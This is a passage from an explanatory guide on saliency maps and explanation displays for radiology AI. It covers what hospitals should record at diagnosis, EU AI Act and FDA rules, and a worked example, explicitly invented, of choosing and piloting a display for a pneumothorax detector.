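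Measurements are easier to defend than saliency maps because clinicians can check and correct them. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental AI, notes that some software outlines the bone and measures the same distance a dentist would.

### What to record

A hospital needs a record made at the time of diagnosis to find out later whether the software helped or misled the physician. The table shows what this record could contain for one film.

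| Entry | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Software, version and threshold | Detector 4.2, threshold 0.50 | Linking a run of errors to an update |
| Score | 0.62 | Checking calibration, and seeing how close the case was |
| Map as displayed | Saved image, with method and color scale | Seeing what the physician saw |
| Finding before the advice | 14:02, no pneumothorax | Separating the physician's reading from the software's influence |
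| Finding after the advice | 14:03, small right pneumothorax, pleural line visible | Counting errors corrected and errors introduced |

The hospital should save the map itself, because random steps in the method or a software update can make the map impossible to reproduce. The record should also note whether the physician opened the overlay. Otherwise, an investigator might attribute an error to a map that nobody looked at.

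The physician's reading before seeing the software's advice is the entry hospitals are most likely to skip and the hardest to reconstruct later. If the record contains only the final diagnosis, a physician who gave up a correct reading looks the same as one who missed the disease from the start. Over 500 films, comparing the readings before and after the advice might show that it led physicians to correct 12 errors and make five new ones, neither of which could be counted from the final diagnoses alone.

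Recording two readings takes time, and physicians may worry that a lawyer will use the first one against them. A single click for "present", "absent" or "unsure" would keep the effort small. A busy department could record both readings for a random sample of films and for every case where the physician and the software disagree. With triage software, the physician knows about the flag before opening the film, so there is no independent first reading. The record should state this instead of having a blank entry.

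### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require saliency maps. Article 13, the closest provision, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. Vendors therefore have to describe any saliency maps their product shows, but they can meet the transparency requirement without maps.

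Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. It gives interpretation tools as an example of what may help. Supervisors must also remain aware of automation bias, so a map that makes physicians accept more wrong advice would work against the article's purpose.

Most diagnostic imaging software will fall under these articles. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that informs a diagnosis. The articles won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the starting date from 2 August 2027. The law firm Orrick confirms in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the changes are in force.

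| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty concerning staff training in AI, softened in 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86, the right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 14, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

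A product already on the market by August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. But the 2030 deadline applies even without such a change, and it may affect some public hospitals.

The requirements for medical devices may also become narrower. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, a new provision lets the Commission limit duties in several articles, including 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Orrick gives the deadline as 2 August 2028, but in the amendment that date applies to separate rules on machinery. Medical devices remain among the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, although the amendment removed machinery from that group.

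Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. They can ask the organization that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer with a letter that doesn't include a saliency map.

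The right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. That list does not include medical devices as such, but it does include systems for triaging emergency patients. Software that determines which patient in an emergency department gets attention first might therefore qualify, even if it is also a medical device. It is less clear whether software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist qualifies. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, so the right already formally applies, although it may have little effect until December 2027.

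The main rule on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions made solely by automated means. It does not cover a diagnosis when a radiologist reads the film and makes the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by their users.

The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organizations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is too short for many disputes in radiology, since a missed lung nodule may not be discovered until years later. A hospital would do better to keep the AI record for as long as it keeps the image.

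### US device classes and guidance

The FDA doesn't require saliency maps either, and it rules them out for triage software. It defines such software, in a passage quoted by the consultancy Innolitics, as software that "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention" to any particular spot on the scan. One mammography product in this class analyzes suspicious regions internally but alerts the radiologist only that the examination needs early attention.

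Software that marks the image belongs in another class. The table lists the four main classes for this kind of product, with their federal regulation numbers.

| Class | What the software does | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (892.2080) | Prioritizes scans for review | Not allowed |
| Medical image analyzer (892.2070) | Draws attention to possible abnormalities | Allowed, and the main purpose |
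| Diagnostic software for suspected cancer (892.2060) | Characterizes a lesion | Neither required nor forbidden |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds and characterizes abnormalities | Allowed |

*Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, includes Chest-CAD among its examples of image analyzers. Chest-CAD highlights and categorizes suspicious regions on chest radiographs. The FDA created the detection and diagnosis class in 2018, when it authorized OsteoDetect, which highlights wrist fractures. A wrist fracture classifier that shows emergency physicians a saliency map would probably belong in that class too.

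Because of these classes, a vendor may sell the same model with a saliency map in one country and without it in another. A hospital should therefore check that a published study tested the version it is being offered.

The evidence the FDA asks for also depends on the class. Labeling for triage software must summarize how well the software prioritizes scans, for instance by how much sooner physicians review urgent images, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. For cancer software, the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (the rule's online text as of June 2026) requires tests showing that the device improves readers' performance. The developer must also describe the algorithm and its limitations, and warn users of situations in which it may fail. A saliency map could be part of such a product,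 but it wouldn't replace any of these tests.

RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that authorities often expect a fully crossed study, in which every reader interprets every case under every condition. If the product displays a saliency map, a buyer can ask whether the readers in the study saw it. Even if they did, comparing their results with unaided reading measures the benefit of the whole product, not the map alone.

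The labeling for cancer software must also describe the intended reading protocol. A hospital can check it to see whether the vendor expects physicians to read the image before seeing the advice, which determines whether they can record a first reading.

The FDA has also published transparency principles jointly with Health Canada and the British regulator. In the letter announcing them, the FDA (2024) describes effective transparency as communicating information that could affect patients' risks and outcomes to everyone involved with the device. The principles, set out in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, list the logic behind an output as information to share, but only when it is available. Neither the principles nor the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is binding. The draft guidance includes an example of a model card, a short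 summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits.

US law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so a vendor can't avoid FDA review by adding a saliency map.

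## A worked choice for a pneumothorax detector

Marlow Bay Hospital, its films and its test results are invented. The hospital's emergency department takes about 1,500 chest radiographs a month, of which about 2% show a pneumothorax. Radiologists read the films during the day. At night, emergency physicians read them alone, and a radiologist checks their readings in the morning. A classifier scores each film from 0 to 100 for pneumothorax and flags those scoring above 50. The hospital now wants a display that helps physicians judge the flags.

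The committee first checks what the product's clearance allows it to display. The FDA summary of Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, reproduced by Innolitics, describes software that does not direct attention to any part of the image, although the Lunit product that Ho and colleagues tested draws heat maps. GE's Critical Care Suite also began as a triage tool. The FDA cleared a version in 2023 that marks the suspected pneumothorax and shows the algorithm's confidence, according to another summary from Innolitics. Marlow Bay's vendor has a similar clearance.

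### The requirement

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Junior emergency physician who has already read the film | Radiologist who has already read the film |
| Decision | Whether to order an ultrasound or CT scan before the patient goes home | Whether to check a spot again before signing the report |
| Time available | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cost of a misleading display | A missed pneumothorax that grows, or a needless scan or chest drain | A wrong report, or time lost on false marks |

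A false alarm can do harm if nobody checks it. Alayyan, Hammad and Majeed (2024), in *A Skinfold Imitating a Pneumothorax*, describe a man in his late 80s whose X-ray seemed to show air around the left lung. A CT scan showed that it was a fold of skin. They advise confirming the diagnosis before any procedure if the patient is stable.

Both groups of readers need help finding the air, and neither has time to study how the classifier works. The committee therefore makes locating small pneumothoraces its first priority. It also requires that the method produce the same map every time and that any saliency map depend on the trained network. Before seeing any results, the committee decides that, to pass, a method must place its strongest point inside the radiologists' outline on at least 36 of 60 small pneumothoraces.

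The test set has 60 films with a large pneumothorax, 60 with a small one (a rim under 2 cm) and 180 with none. Many are portable films, because Ho and colleagues found that readers were less accurate on these. Some show skin folds, or chest tubes still in place after the lung has re-expanded. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that one commercial model's specificity fell below 80% in some groups of films with related findings. The researchers suspected that the model mistook these findings for the pneumothorax itself, even after it had resolved.

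### Removing the candidates

The committee considers plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and a segmentation model that the vendor trained on outlined pneumothoraces. The vendor runs the tests that need access to the classifier's internals.

The hospital rejects LIME first because its maps vary from run to run. When the hospital runs it five times on each of 40 films, the most important segment changes on 11 of them. Fixing the random seed would only hide this variation. LIME also takes about 10 seconds a map, which would use up all of a radiologist's time.

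Integrated gradients fails next. The vendor's black baseline has the same brightness as much of the trapped air. When the vendor replaces the air on the large pneumothorax films with ordinary lung texture, the average score falls from 88 to 31, so the classifier relies on that area. But only 6% of the maps' total value falls there. A gray baseline fixes this, but the maps still look much the same after the vendor randomizes the network's weights. Arun and colleagues saw the same failure on their pneumothorax films.

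The remaining candidates go through the localization test, together with a fixed map made by averaging the outlines from other films.

| | Large pneumothoraces found, of 60 | Small pneumothoraces found, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average outline | 22 | 9 |
| Plain gradients | 17 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 46 | 18 |
| Segmentation model | 56 | 39 |

Plain gradients do worse than a map that ignores the patient, so the committee removes them.

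Grad-CAM passes the random-weights test and finds most large pneumothoraces, but physicians seldom need help with those. Its 5 cm grid cells are too coarse to outline a rim of air less than 2 cm wide, and a finer grid would require retraining the classifier. The committee removes Grad-CAM from the clinical display and keeps it for investigating errors.

Only the segmentation model passes. Published results suggest that a real segmentation model could be useful but imperfect. GE's product marked at least part of the pneumothorax in 98.1% of cases and the correct set of lung regions in 67.8%. Its sensitivity was 96.3% for large pneumothoraces and 75.0% for small ones. Its average Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the product's marked area and the reference area divided by the sum of the two areas, was 0.705.

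Buyers should ask for the Dice score on films that show a pneumothorax. *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection* (2026) reports 0.94 over all image patches but 0.62 on those with a pneumothorax. Most of the difference comes from healthy patches that the software correctly left blank.

Segmentation models can also be more stable than saliency methods after retraining. When Arun and colleagues trained the same segmentation network twice, the outputs had a similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.643 for the best saliency method.

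### Estimating the benefit

Studies of similar products give a rough idea of what the whole system could achieve. In *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation* (2024), 18 frontline clinicians in England read 395 films with and without GE's algorithm. With it, their sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 78.1%, and junior readers' sensitivity rose from 56.0% to 77.7%. If Marlow Bay's physicians improved as much, they would find about two more of the 20 pneumothoraces in every 1,000 films, or about four more if all the readers were junior. But the hospital already shows the score, so adding the outline would bring only part of this improvement.

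The vendor also offers to show a typical pneumothorax from its archive instead of an outline. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes gave higher accuracy than example images when the advice was right (92.8% against 85.3%) and slightly lower accuracy when it was wrong (23.6% against 26.1%). If p is the share of advice that is right, boxes give higher overall accuracy when

92.8p + 23.6(1 − p) > 85.3p + 26.1(1 − p)

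This simplifies to 7.5p > 2.5(1 − p), so boxes do better when p is above 25%.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 82.3% |

Marlow Bay should not use the last row, even though its classifier is right on about 95% of films, because most of its correct answers are "no pneumothorax" and come without an outline. When an outline appears, the hospital expects the flag to be right only about 42% of the time. At that rate, the advantage of boxes shrinks to 1.7 percentage points.

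Even that advantage is uncertain. If we treat every reading as independent, the margin of error is about 3 points for the 7.5-point benefit and about 8 points for the 2.5-point loss. At the unfavorable end of both ranges, boxes would do better only if more than about 72% of the advice were right. The advice was also simulated, and radiologists had placed the boxes. When the advice was correct, the boxes' advantage was smaller on pneumothorax films than overall.

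In the Milan mammography study, radiologists followed 36.1% of wrong advice when they saw the advice alone and 17.8% when it came with Grad-CAM maps. A tool that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases makes 50 errors. At the same rates, physicians would follow about 18 of those errors with advice alone and about 9 with the maps.

The difference of nine gives all errors equal weight. Suppose 47 of the 50 errors are false alarms and three are missed pneumothoraces, and the hospital considers a miss that the physician follows as bad as 20 followed false alarms. If the display halved the number of followed errors of both kinds, total harm would also halve. But when the detector misses a pneumothorax, the display usually has no mark that could look wrong to the physician. If the display halved only the followed false alarms, total harm would fall by about 22%.

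The calculation also leaves out the 950 cases in which the tool is right, where a poor map could make physicians reject good advice. The Milan figures come from a test of six breast radiologists with altered recommendations and Grad-CAM maps, so they are weak evidence about emergency physicians who see an outline.

### The decision

The committee chooses the score with the segmentation outline and no saliency map, mainly because the outline finds small pneumothoraces and a physician can check it against the film in seconds. The calculations alone don't settle the choice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* offers some support. In 211 of 339 readings where emergency physicians had missed a subtle pneumothorax, a box and score then led them to order a CT scan. However, all the advice in that study was correct.

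The classifier and the segmentation model can disagree, so the hospital needs a rule for each combination. The table applies the rates from the hospital's test set to 1,000 ordinary films. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because the test set has more skin folds and tubes than usual.

| Score | Outline | Films with pneumothorax | Films without | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
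| Above 50 | Drawn | 16 | 22 | "Possible pneumothorax. Check the outlined area for a lung edge." |
| Above 50 | None | 2 | 27 | "Possible pneumothorax, no location found. Check both lungs." |
| 50 or below | Drawn, but hidden | Fewer than 1 | 49 | "No pneumothorax flagged. This does not rule one out." |
| 50 or below | None | 2 | 882 | "No pneumothorax flagged. This does not rule one out." |

The hospital hides outlines on unflagged films because physicians would have to check about 150 of them to find one more pneumothorax. The vendor offers to make the segmentation model more sensitive so that every flag has an outline. The committee declines, because Kayser and colleagues found that convincing explanations of wrong advice mislead physicians.

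Every outline also carries the message "A separate program drew this outline. It does not explain the score." The user guide adds that nobody should make or confirm a diagnosis from the software alone, a limit that GE's clearance also states. The warning on unflagged films is there because mammography readers found far fewer cancers when the software had not marked them, as AuntMinnie reported. The warning may not prevent readers from missing pneumothoraces in the same way, so the pilot has to check whether they do.

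### The pilot

For the first month the software runs without showing its results to anyone. The hospital compares its output with the radiologists' reports and corrects the estimates in the table. It also trains physicians on films that the software got wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Milan researchers recommend such training. They also recommend that readers first interpret each film unaided and record that reading, and that teaching sessions cover cases where the reader and the software disagreed.

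For the next three months, physicians record "present", "absent" or "unsure" before they see any AI output. The system then randomly shows either the score alone or the score with the outline and its text. A radiologist who has not seen the output reviews all flagged films and a random sample of the others. Without that sample, the hospital would mostly learn about the pneumothoraces that the software had already found.

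The hospital should analyze emergency physicians and radiologists separately. In the experiment with 220 physicians, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only when the software's confidence was high, while radiologists did so only when it was low. A confidence score next to an outline could therefore affect the day and night readers differently.

The pilot must also count actual CT scans. In the Turkish study, physicians' stated intention to order a scan rose by 5.7 percentage points on films without a pneumothorax, which would mean about 56 more scans per 1,000 films. Some of that rise probably came from how the researchers scored the answers, because they counted a physician who first answered "pneumothorax present" as not ordering a scan, even if the physician had intended to order one.

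Three months would provide about 4,500 films, with 90 pneumothoraces and 220 false flags. With the false flags split between two displays, the pilot could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in how often physicians follow them, so it should detect an effect as large as Milan's. For pneumothoraces found, the smallest detectable difference would be about 18 points. The pilot therefore can't show that the outline is safe for patients with a pneumothorax, and the hospital also needs a reader study with more positive films.

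After the pilot, any of these signs should reopen the choice:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes either model, the threshold or the display | Repeat the 300-film test before the update goes live |
| The hospital installs a new X-ray machine or takes many more portable films | Test 100 films of the new kind |
| Fewer than 17 of about 100 monthly flags are correct, when 26 is normal | Look for a change in patients, equipment or software |
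| A physician gives up a correct reading after seeing the output | Review each case, and the display if cases recur |
| CT scans increase but physicians find no more pneumothoraces | Reconsider the threshold and the wording |
| A patient receives a chest drain because of a false flag | Switch off the display until the review is complete |

### If the reader is a developer

A developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier can rule out the segmentation model first, because it could outline the air perfectly even if the classifier relied on a chest tube. Grad-CAM becomes the main choice because its output depends on the trained network, and a coarse patch over a tube is enough to raise suspicion.

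LIME is also used again, as a second source of ideas. One developer interviewed by Boggust and colleagues wanted maps that vary between runs, because a model may have several sets of features that are each enough to produce its answer. Another preferred maps that show every relevant feature, even if the maps are cluttered. Some of LIME's variation is only sampling noise, so a segment that appears in one run needs testing before it counts as a finding.

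The objection to a black baseline is weaker here because a chest tube is bright. Integrated gradients still failed the random-weights test on this classifier, so the developer leaves it out.

Suppose the Grad-CAM map peaks on a chest tube in 70 of 200 correctly flagged films. The developer erases the tubes from those 70 films, and the classifier stops flagging 31 of them. When the developer instead erases a strip of the same size elsewhere as a control, the classifier stops flagging only two. The classifier also flags 21 of 50 films in which the tube remains but the lung has re-expanded.

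The developer then calculates sensitivity separately for patients with a tube (96%) and without one (71%). Patients with a tube are already receiving treatment, so the lower figure is the one that matters to an emergency physician at night. The developer should retrain the classifier with more images of untreated pneumothoraces and of re-expanded lungs with tubes, then repeat the tests.
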